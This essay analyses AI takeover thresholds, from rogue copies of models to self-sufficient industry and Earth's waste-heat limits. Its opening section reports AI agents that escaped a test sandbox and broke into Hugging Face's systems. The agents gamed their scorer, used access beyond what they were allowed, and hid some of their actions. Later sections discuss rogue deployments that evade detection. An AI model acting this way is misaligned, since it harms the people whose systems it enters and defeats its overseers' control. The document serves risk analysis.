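METR's forecast assumed no break in the trend and covered only the period to April 2026. The events of that July involved newer models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards because it was measuring how well the agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI says they reached the internet on 8 July and that the intrusion into Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

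OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

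The agents had the narrow goal of scoring well on a test, and they looked for access, information and credentials because these would help them do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that abandoned their own tasks to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. This fits the argument that acquiring resources is useful for many goals, although training had also rewarded similar cheating.

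The incident was not autonomous replication. OpenAI had launched the agents, and the message board grew because existing agents discovered it. In the intrusion, the agents controlled outside servers by sending them commands, while the models ran in OpenAI's research environment. A server that handles datasets may not have the chips to run a large AI model. But the agents gained and shared access to other people's computers, which is part of what a replicating system would need. Only months earlier, AISI had reported that models had low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in a simulated network attack. The agents in July had the advantage of working in a large group.

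OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the network, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded the software store they were using to exchange messages, and it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline and removed the agents' credentials, and the later rebuild wiped the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board and found a new way onto the internet.

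Wiping the board had removed the agents' messages but not the tendencies that produced them. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while agents could use the earlier board, and the company attributes some of the behaviour to that training. In the births-and-removals model, the wipe was a burst of removals that left the source of new agents in place.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, and found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, by which time agents had been reaching the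 internet for 11 days.

Containment took more than a week. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 of the storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, OpenAI shut down one more version of the model that it had missed. It took this long even though OpenAI controlled the computers, outside experts were helping, and there was no sign that the missed version was trying to hide.

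Most of the damage was reversible. The companies could replace passwords and rebuild servers, and OpenAI could stop the models. But agents had copied some private information into a public dataset, and OpenAI could not make it private again. Similarly, if strangers downloaded a system's weights from a public website, shutting down the website would not delete their copies.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gives her personal view that the incident went more than halfway from earlier cases of cheating to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Writing in August, she thought that within six months agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside the company without its knowledge. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to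 detect them. The July agents had tried to manipulate records of their own actions, and investigators found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had concealed some of what it had done. The agents did this to fool the scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra worries that later agents would hide better, so there might not be another warning this clear.

Her forecast depends on agents becoming more capable and on companies failing to tighten their controls in the meantime. A commenter on her post asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on a machine with no internet connection. OpenAI had given agents a restricted route to software packages because some tasks needed them. After the incident, it removed the software store from the agents' environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections. Such isolation is a well-understood precaution, but it makes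 some work slower or impossible. The July incident is better evidence that OpenAI had underestimated its agents than that nobody can contain such agents.

### Whether people could remove every copy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI systems that have copied themselves widely may be hard to eradicate. If people missed even one copy, the system would survive. OpenAI's overlooked version shows on a small scale how easily a search can miss something, even when the searchers own all the computers.

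Large models need scarce and expensive hardware, which limits where an uncontrolled copy could run. GPT-4 is unofficially estimated to have 1.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size fill 1.8 terabytes. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds about a tenth of that, so a single running copy needs at least ten such chips. Few people own that many. Most of these chips are in data centres, where they use a lot of electricity and whoever pays for it might notice the copy. A model of this size could not spread across millions of home computers as ordinary viruses do, because it could not run on them.

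The hardware argument is a good reason to expect that people could keep the number of running copies down, at least for the largest models. It is a weaker reason to expect eradication, because storing a model is much easier than running it. The same 1.8 terabytes fit on a cheap hard drive that needs no electricity when idle. If investigators shut down every running copy and then stopped looking, somebody could start the system again from a stored one. Carlsmith is therefore probably right about stored copies, even if the hardware argument is right about running ones. But a stored copy does nothing until a person or another running system loads it, and the new copy then faces the same investigators as the old ones did.

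The protection that hardware requirements provide may also weaken over time. AISI notes that the cost of developing a system with a given level of capability has historically fallen quickly. If the hardware needed to run such a system halved every year, a system that needs ten chips today would need only one in a little over three years. The remaining protection would depend on how small a model can be and still earn money, install itself and hide. At one byte per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 7 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of many home computers. If a model of that size could ever replicate, tracing large purchases of chips would no longer help much.

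Scarce hardware doesn't protect against the rogue deployment that Cotra describes. An AI company already owns the chips and pays for the electricity, so hidden agents there wouldn't have to earn money. They could multiply as fast as they could start new jobs without attracting attention, and an estimated doubling time of 60 days might be far too long. The company could inspect its own machines or turn them all off without searching the whole internet, but it might not know that it needed to.

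Escaped copies may also become easier to find over time. A copy's weights stay as they were when it escaped, while defenders can use each new generation of AI to look for it. A growing population could start to shrink just because detection had improved. The copies could keep up if they could improve themselves, but AI research takes large amounts of compute, and a group hiding on rented servers would find it hard to use that much without someone noticing the charges. They would also still depend on people to make the chips and run the power stations.

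## Factories that build factories without human labour

The next proposed threshold is the point at which AI-directed machines can maintain and expand the whole industrial base, from mines to chip factories, without human labour. An AI system would then no longer depend on people for chips and electricity. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the result as a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years.

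The threshold matters for control because, until machines can do every job that keeps an AI system running, the people who do the remaining jobs can refuse to work.

### What people could withhold

If people stopped cooperating with an AI system, the speed of the effect would depend on what they withheld. A data centre that loses its electricity stops once its backup generators run out of fuel. Without repairs, it would deteriorate over weeks or months. Cutting off new chips would take years to have much effect. If a tenth of a system's chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. The system would therefore need enough power stations and repair robots when cooperation ended to keep running until it could build its own chip factories.

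An AI system's dependence on human labour gives people control over it only if enough of them see a reason to withhold their labour and do so. During the Second World War, power stations and factories in occupied Europe kept running for the occupiers because workers needed wages and feared punishment. An AI system that could pay, deceive or threaten enough people could manage without robots for a while.

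### From coached workers to very small machines

In an industrial explosion, growth in physical production accelerates once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research and data about them cost more to collect. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots even if it had a perfect design. If this is right, AI systems will for a period be able to out-think people but still need them for physical work.

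Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors they wear, advising them in real time and planning the work of whole factories. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo similarly describes superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that people leaving desk jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these would raise output twelvefold, which they round to tenfold. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

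Robots then replace the human workers. A large set of factories reproduces as a whole by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot needs to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but more efficient designs would probably follow.

The last stage uses very small machines, because small things can reproduce faster. Halving the width of a cube doubles its surface relative to its volume, so the smaller cube can take in material faster for its weight. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that such comparisons prove physical things can double very fast, but calls them weak evidence about AI,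 since rats don't have to build mines and power lines before they can breed.

### How long the first doubling would take

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling of the robot population would take. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in the method that divides the value of factories and equipment by the value they add each year. Their note gives US manufacturing output in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series gives value added as $2.67 trillion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* tables give manufacturing's fixed assets as $5.46 trillion. The ratio is about two years either way. They also print the formula with the numerator and denominator swapped,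 though they apply it correctly.

Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing new capital, which makes the estimate of a two-year doubling time too optimistic, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, so at a price of $100,000 it would cover its cost in five months. But that price is based on spreading the cost of the robot factory over many years. If a factory's cost is normally spread over ten years and robots double every year, the price of each robot has to cover ten times as much of that cost. Building factories in weeks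 would also be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace paid human thinking.

The two methods agree only after adjustments that are rough guesses. Before adjustment, the first gave two years and the second gave five months. Davidson and Hadshar also answer inconsistently, giving "on the order of a year" in their main text and "a few years" at the end of an appendix. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

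### Thirty doublings

Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, and if a robot takes half as much effort to make, the robot population can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy data on how quickly robot costs would fall. Across the whole economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot costs would halve after between one and five.

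Thirty doublings multiply a stock by about a billion, roughly the increase from today's number of humanoid robots to the largest number that Davidson and Hadshar think Earth could power. The table shows how long thirty doublings take if the first takes a year.

| Doublings needed before the growth rate doubles | Time for 30 doublings | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| It never doubles | 30 years | 1 year |
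| 5 | 9.8 years | 11 days |
| 3 | 6.0 years | 17 hours |
| 1 | 2.0 years | a fraction of a second |

The middle case takes six years because the first three doublings take three years and each later set of three takes half as long as the one before. The robot stock grows only eightfold in the first three years, then by a factor of more than 100 million in the next three. People would have the most time to act while there were still few robots.

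The calculation leaves out construction and delivery times, material shortages and any decision to slow down. It also assumes that every kind of equipment gets cheaper as fast as robots do. Nobody can build a factory in 17 hours, so the doubling time must stop falling at some point. The six years would become about seven if the doubling time never fell below a month, and sixteen and a half if it never fell below six months.

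### What a whole economy needs to copy itself

Factories also need mines, power stations and railways, which have to double too. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, includes them by using US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. His model assumes full automation but no other new technology. It looks for the fastest growth rate r at which every industry can expand together:

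x = Ax + Dx + rKx.

Here x is the output of each industry, Ax is the goods that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and rKx is the new equipment needed for growth at rate r. Nothing is left over for people to consume. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic costs. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Plants run as in wartime | Plants never stop |
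|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder's estimate is better evidence than either of Davidson and Hadshar's methods because it counts the whole supply chain and relies on processes that already work. It supports their figure of about a year. It also shows that robots wouldn't be the main bottleneck. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000, a robot would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would still take about a year to double because machinery and buildings take longer to reproduce.

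However, his figures cast some doubt on the tenfold gain from coached workers. Running every existing plant every hour of the week would little more than double the growth rate, so most of a tenfold rise in output would have to come from faster machines or many more of them.

An economy could not start doubling every year as soon as robots were good enough, because machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to about 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Binder estimates that the United States would need several years to make this change. The shift would be visible in ordinary economic statistics, though people might mistake it for a welcome boom.

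### A power system that repays its energy in days

Energy production is the tightest constraint in Binder's model, so later in *The AI Industrial Explosion* he designs a solar power system for rapid reproduction. He measures it by its energy payback time, which is how long it takes to generate as much energy as it took to build.

Binder's solar panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out on the ground and fix with steel staples. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers 40 watts on average, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so it generates the energy used to make it in about 1.2 days. Including cables, converters, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raises this to about ten days. After adding the factories that make all this and the time needed to build them, he finds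 that the system could double in 16 days at the fastest. Across four designs, with varying transport delays, the shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month. Epoch AI summarises this as doubling "on the scale of weeks".

The main saving comes from building everything to last one year instead of the usual 25. Some of the technology is unproven. Nobody has deployed the solar cells at scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in the batteries for only hundreds of hours.

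The figure of weeks applies to the power system, not the economy. In a version of the model that uses current technology and removes equipment needed only for human workers, the economy doubles in about seven months. Making energy free would reduce this only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then become the constraint. Binder also thinks chips and robots, with their long supply chains, might be harder to speed up than energy.

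*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 1995 proposal by Lackner and Wendt for a self-expanding solar array, in which a colony of specialised machines would use sunlight, dirt and air to build more solar cells and more machines. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, the colony would double every six months until a built-in constraint stopped it. Designers can therefore build a limit into self-replicating industry. The danger arises when an agent whose goal has no such limit directs the machines.

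### What could hold the growth back

Binder's tables group many products together, so they can't show when a factory lacks only one machine it needs. A chip factory relies on specialised suppliers in several countries, and no company or government controls them all. An AI system working for one company or government would have to trade with suppliers outside its control, and they could refuse to sell.

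Some of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that skilled workers have it but nobody has written it down. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, discuss tacit knowledge, among other issues, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. During the coaching stage, AI could learn some of this knowledge by watching workers through their phones, which would gradually remove people's advantage.

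A self-replicating industrial system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) also requires such a system to provide its own assembly techniques. Even a system that makes 99% of its parts by weight can't double unless its supply of the other 1% doubles too. If the missing parts are chips, whoever makes them can stop the growth. A stockpile ten times as large as the number of chips in use would last only about three and a half doublings. The RepRap, a 3D printer with partial closure, prints copies of its own plastic parts, but *Are self replicating machines feasible* treats printing its motors and electronics as a step that engineers have yet to demonstrate.

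Scarce materials look like a weaker objection, at least for the first several doublings. Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output. Together with smaller increases for other ores, this would barely change the growth rate. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most oil reserves. Switching to conventional solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time to about 18 months. His thin-film system would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, five or six times current world power use. But he thinks designs without caesium should be possible and that seawater could supply iodine.

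The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Robot factories would also need land, permits, insurance and customers, which smarter AI would not by itself make available sooner.

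This is a strong reason to expect existing firms to change slowly, but a new industrial system wouldn't have to wait for them. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's industrial capacity and doubles it every year, while everyone else's grows by 3% a year. It would overtake the rest of the world in about seven years, which could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would have good reason to copy it, and Binder argues in Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* that competition makes restraint unstable. So slow adoption would probably only delay the explosion, unless the countries able to start one agreed to hold back.

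Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview objected that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation and accepts that it may not happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research might not do so by itself. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that even partial automation could cause a short-term surge in growth if many tasks were automated in less than ten years.

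### Robots in 2026

Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run a factory where robots assemble other robots, unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. But people elsewhere still supply the factory's metals, chips and electricity, and nobody has built an industrial system that reproduces itself without human labour.

Humanoid robots are far scarcer and more expensive than these estimates assume. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 in total by May 2025, by Davidson and Hadshar's deliberately generous count. Binder wrote in 2026 that they cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and do much of the engineering individually. Tesla hopes eventually to sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000. On Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions, a $200,000 robot would take ten months to pay for itself, even if it could already do everything a good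 human worker can.

Factories cannot yet build other factories without human labour. Binder's August 2026 article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the spread of robots conditional on AI that can do the cognitive work people do. He concedes that current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence, though he thinks advanced AI would solve both problems. Better AI could quickly improve the robots' control through software, but making hands, motors and batteries in large numbers would still take new factories.

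### Whether dependence on people would end suddenly

The amount of human work in industry would probably decline gradually, but people's power to stop production need not decline with it. If machines do 99% of the work and the remaining 1% is essential, production still stops if the remaining workers refuse to do it. Each of those workers supports a hundred times as much output as before, so a single refusal does more damage. People lose this power only when machines can do the last essential task.

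Before that happens, people's power could become much harder to use. An AI system that needs a thousand workers instead of a million has far fewer people to keep cooperating, and can pay them extremely well, watch them closely or train replacements. It could also stockpile spare parts to outlast a strike. A government that wanted to preserve human labour as a safeguard would therefore need to keep enough people in essential jobs, with the skills to do them and the freedom to refuse.

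It would be hard to tell when factories no longer needed human labour, because people may still be employed in jobs that machines could do. A company may keep them because they are cheaper than robots or because the law requires it. An AI system that wanted people to feel secure would also have a reason to leave them in jobs it no longer needed them to do. The only certain test would be to withdraw all human labour and see whether production continued.

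People would still have other means of control after this point. Factories, mines and solar farms are large and easy to find, so a government could seize them, cut their power lines or bomb them. But a growing system might be able to defend itself, and by then people might rely on it for food and electricity. If it doubled in size every year, a government that spent three years deciding what to do would face a system eight times as large.

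## The limits of Earth's energy and heat

An industry cannot keep doubling every year for long unless it expands beyond Earth. Sunlight, land and minerals are finite, and every machine gives off heat that Earth has to radiate into space. People could be in serious trouble well before industry reaches these limits, because they need a cooler planet than machines do.

### Nine doublings of power

About 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Davidson and Hadshar suppose that 5% of it, or 10,000 terawatts, could run humanoid robots as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts. That would power 100 trillion robots, or about two for every three square metres of land.

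The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), a study of how long a planet can support a growing technological civilisation. This is an average of about 20 terawatts, so reaching 10,000 terawatts would take a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. The robot population needs thirty doublings to reach its limit only because there are so few humanoid robots today, and industry as a whole starts much closer to the limit. Nine doublings would take about 315 years if energy use grew by 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800, or nine years if it doubled every year.

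The figure of 100 trillion leaves out the energy needed to build the robots. At an assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram, which is more than steel needs but less than aluminium does, building a 70-kilogram robot would take as much energy as running it for 2.2 years. While the population was doubling every year, construction would use more power than operation, and 10,000 terawatts would support only about 40 trillion robots.

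### The heat from 10,000 terawatts

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel would otherwise keep their energy locked up, so using them adds heat to what Earth already receives from the Sun. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat away. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which gives Balbi and Lingam the formula

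ΔT = T₀[(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1].

Here T₀ is Earth's present average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the added heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

Waste heat from today's energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Human-emitted greenhouse gases trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so waste heat is a negligible part of present global warming. But 10,000 terawatts from fusion or fission would add about 20 watts per square metre, for which the formula gives nearly 6°C of warming.

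The true warming would probably be higher than the formula's estimate, because the formula ignores feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on an added 1.2 watts per square metre in industrial regions, it gave 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. If the same ratio held at 20 watts per square metre, the warming would be 7 to 9°C, but a test at 1.2 watts is weak evidence for what would happen at 20.

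The first three levels of warming in the table come from Balbi and Lingam, who took them from research on ecosystems, heat stress and planetary atmospheres. At the last level, the average surface temperature reaches 100°C. The power figures are calculated with Balbi and Lingam's formula.

| Warming | Possible effect | Power, in terawatts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 | 9 |
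| 12°C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 22,000 | 10 |
| 42°C | Earth begins to lose its water to space | 88,000 | 12 |
| 85°C | Water boils at the surface | 220,000 | 13.4 |

Scientists disagree about whether the danger level is 6°C or 12°C, but only one doubling separates them. A doubling takes 35 years at 2% annual growth, and one year for an industry that doubles annually. Making machines efficient enough to do the same work with a tenth of the heat would delay reaching the limit by only 3.3 doublings.

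Concern about the heat from human energy use predates concern about AI. In 1969 the Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that, at the growth rates of his time, human heat production would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Growth has since slowed, so the dates in newer studies are later.

Temperature would lag behind power, because the oceans absorb so much heat. Warming the entire oceans by one degree takes about 6 × 10²⁴ joules, or 19 years of output at 10,000 terawatts. The surface would warm much sooner, since heat mixes downwards slowly, but it would still take years to reach the temperatures in the table. An industry that doubled every year could therefore pass the level of power that leads to 12°C of warming when the effects of the 6°C level were only starting to appear.

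The same delay matters for a scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. As a review in The Spectator summarises it, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet heats to temperatures that only machines can stand. Hourly copying would supply the power quickly enough, because a single one-kilowatt generator would multiply into enough generators to produce 10,000 terawatts in 43 hours. But even at 220,000 terawatts, heating all the water in the oceans to boiling point would take at least 80 years, and the heat on land would kill people long before that.

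### Why solar power behaves differently

Solar panels can add heat to the Earth, because a dark panel absorbs light that the ground beneath it would have reflected back into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), an essay on AI and waste heat, therefore goes too far when it calls solar power thermodynamically safe because it uses energy that was already arriving.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that 30% of the light a solar panel absorbs is new heat for the planet if the panel reflects no sunlight and the ground beneath it would have reflected 30%. A panel that turns 20% of its light into electricity absorbs five watts for every watt it delivers, so it adds 1.5 watts of heat. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases three watts for every watt it delivers. On these assumptions, solar power adds half as much heat as nuclear power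 for the same amount of electricity. More efficient panels would add less, and so would panels over the sea, which reflects little sunlight.

The heat that solar panels could add to Earth is also limited. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, it would absorb all the sunlight that reached it and warm by about 27°C, before counting climate feedbacks. Fusion isn't limited by incoming sunlight, and the heavy hydrogen in seawater could supply 10,000 terawatts for millions of years.

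With solar power, land runs out before heat becomes the main problem. Binder's thin panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, so covering all the land on Earth would yield only 6,000 terawatts even if every site were sunny. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) reaches the same total by assuming panels of 30% efficiency and eight hours of strong light a day. Davidson and Hadshar's 10,000 terawatts would therefore need panels on the oceans or in orbit as well.

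Solar panels compete with farms and forests for land and sunlight. Panels on a tenth of Earth's land would supply 600 terawatts, about five doublings above today's energy use, and would leave enough farmland to feed most people. Covering the rest of the land would take only 3.3 more doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling a year.

### Whether materials would run out first

Some materials would run short before land or the capacity to shed heat did. Binder's limits for oil, caesium and iodine are only about two doublings away.

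Engineers can often replace a scarce material or recover its atoms from old machines, but they can do neither with waste heat. A material shortage is also more likely to slow growth than to end it. Freitas gives an extreme example in his study of self-replicating robots too small to see. Sulphur is so scarce in living things and rock, compared with what the published designs need, that gathering it could make each robot take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. A copy that would otherwise take 100 seconds could then take a little over an hour, which is still extremely fast. Freitas also expected that better designs could reduce the need for several of the other scarce elements.

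The first limit that an industry could not avoid through better design would be heat if it ran on fusion or fission, and land if it ran on solar panels on the ground.

### Robots that consume the biosphere

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, asked how quickly tiny robots could turn all living things into copies of themselves. People often call this the "grey goo" problem, and Freitas calls it global ecophagy, meaning the eating of the environment. Nobody has built such a robot, and he thought it very unlikely that one would arise by accident.

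Living things would be useful to these robots because they contain both carbon for building and chemical energy for power. Freitas estimated that the simplest such robot would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed them down, its descendants could use up all the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from a single point, but releasing them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes.

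Heat is a much stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots releases 100 megajoules. Half of the robots appear in the final doubling, so half of the heat does too. If the robots finish that doubling quickly, they overheat the material they consume. The final doubling would have to take 20 months to keep warming to about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate monitoring would detect at once. Allowing 19°C of warming would cut this to about four months, and letting the surface reach the boiling point of water would cut it to 12 days.

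Freitas concluded that the heat would reveal the robots in time for people to respond. He recommended that satellites monitor the whole planet for unexplained hot spots, and that governments ban experiments with self-replicating hardware that can find its own resources.

His 20 months looks too long by his own figures. Holding the warming to 4°C means releasing about 10,000 terawatts of extra heat, which adds up to 5 × 10²³ joules over 20 months. But he estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. Unless the robots had another fuel, they could keep up that rate of heating for only about four months. People would then have much less time between noticing the warming and losing the biosphere.

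The cryptographer Hal Finney disputed the scenario on other grounds. In a message that Lorrey (2000) quotes in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, he argued that growing slowly for 20 months made no sense because somebody was bound to notice the robots eventually, and that somewhat faster growth was more plausible. If he is right, monitoring is useful only when defences are ready beforehand. Freitas and Merkle later accepted that such defences would take significant effort to develop and deploy, but thought they were feasible.

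Another of Freitas's cases allows even less time. Airborne robots that fed on carbon dioxide and sunlight would reach 1% of the density needed to block the Sun after 1.85 days, and the full density 3.5 hours later. He expected better dust monitors to detect them earlier. He also noted that their growth would stop accelerating once they shaded one another, and proposed that defensive robots could then filter them out of the air with fine nets.

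A large AI-run industry would have less reason than these robots to consume living things. Freitas estimates that coal deposits hold at least nine times as much carbon as the biosphere, and seawater more than thirty times as much. The chemical energy in every plant and animal on Earth would power a 10,000-terawatt industry for about four months. The industry would be more likely to kill the biosphere through heat and shade than by consuming it for raw material.

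People could find such an industry without infrared satellites, because at 100 terawatts, 1% of the way to the heat limit, it would use five times as much energy as the whole world does now. But Freitas's argument depends on police and defenders having technology as good as the robots'. If an AI system controlled most of the world's industry, people could measure its heat accurately and still be unable to turn it off.

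### Damage that cooling would not repair

The heating itself is reversible. If the power stations shut down, Earth would radiate away the excess heat, and the surface would cool substantially within years or decades, though the deep ocean would take longer. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, continues to warm the planet long after it is emitted.

Extinction is irreversible, and it could begin at temperatures well below those at which machines would have to stop growing. The 6°C threshold for a collapse of biodiversity comes from computer models of ecosystems in which the loss of one species causes the loss of others that depend on it. Those models are uncertain, but the geological record partly supports them, since a couple of past mass extinctions came with temperature changes of about 10°C. Machines might keep working until the surface was near boiling, more than four doublings of waste heat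 later. Once waste heat far exceeds sunlight, each further doubling raises the absolute temperature by 19%, or about 70°C for a planet already at boiling point.

This leaves a range of power use, from about 10,000 to 220,000 terawatts, in which machines could continue to expand while the biosphere died. If their power use doubled every year, they would cross this range in less than five years.

Some people would survive 12°C of warming. Some regions would remain tolerable, and people elsewhere could live in cooled buildings if they had electricity and food. But the people in cooled buildings would depend on whoever ran the power stations for both.

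An agent that wanted to protect people could also cool the planet. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so blocking 8% of it would offset the heat from 10,000 terawatts. Plants and solar panels would get 8% less light, but that would be far better for people than 6°C of warming. The heat limit therefore depends partly on how many resources the agent is willing to devote to cooling.

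### Whether the limit would restrain an agent

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. It can keep growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable and dies out, it can slow down or shrink, or it can move its industry into space. On the first path, the damage eventually stops the growth of a species that needs the biosphere. The damage would not restrain machines in the same way, since they could survive the conditions that killed everything else.

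Zhu and Zhu argue that AI might reduce waste heat at first, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. They warn that an autonomous AI economy would later expand until its own heat outweighed the savings. They give no figure for the planet's limit, but even eliminating all of today's human energy use, which is 0.2% of 10,000 terawatts, would barely delay reaching it.

The obvious response for an agent whose goal can never be fully met is to expand beyond the planet. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2024) suggests that waste heat might drive a civilisation to spread out so that it can shed the heat more easily. The paper compares ten scenarios for around the year 3000, with energy use ranging from a twentieth of today's level to about 17,000 times as much. Only one scenario exceeds 10,000 terawatts, and in that one artificial intelligences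 have expanded through the solar system. The scenarios are imagined futures designed to be consistent, not forecasts, but they show that a civilisation can spread widely without using much energy. Growth on this scale therefore depends on what the agent wants.

Whether the agent spares people then depends on whether it thinks doing so is worth the resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists boiling oceans and a dismantled biosphere among the ways industrial expansion might kill people by default, unless the AI cared enough to spend resources on keeping them alive. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, rejects the idea that an agent that cared slightly about people would therefore give them a small share of its resources. In a reply that another reader copied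 into the discussion, Soares says that a rogue superintelligence would at best leave humanity as something like zoo animals.

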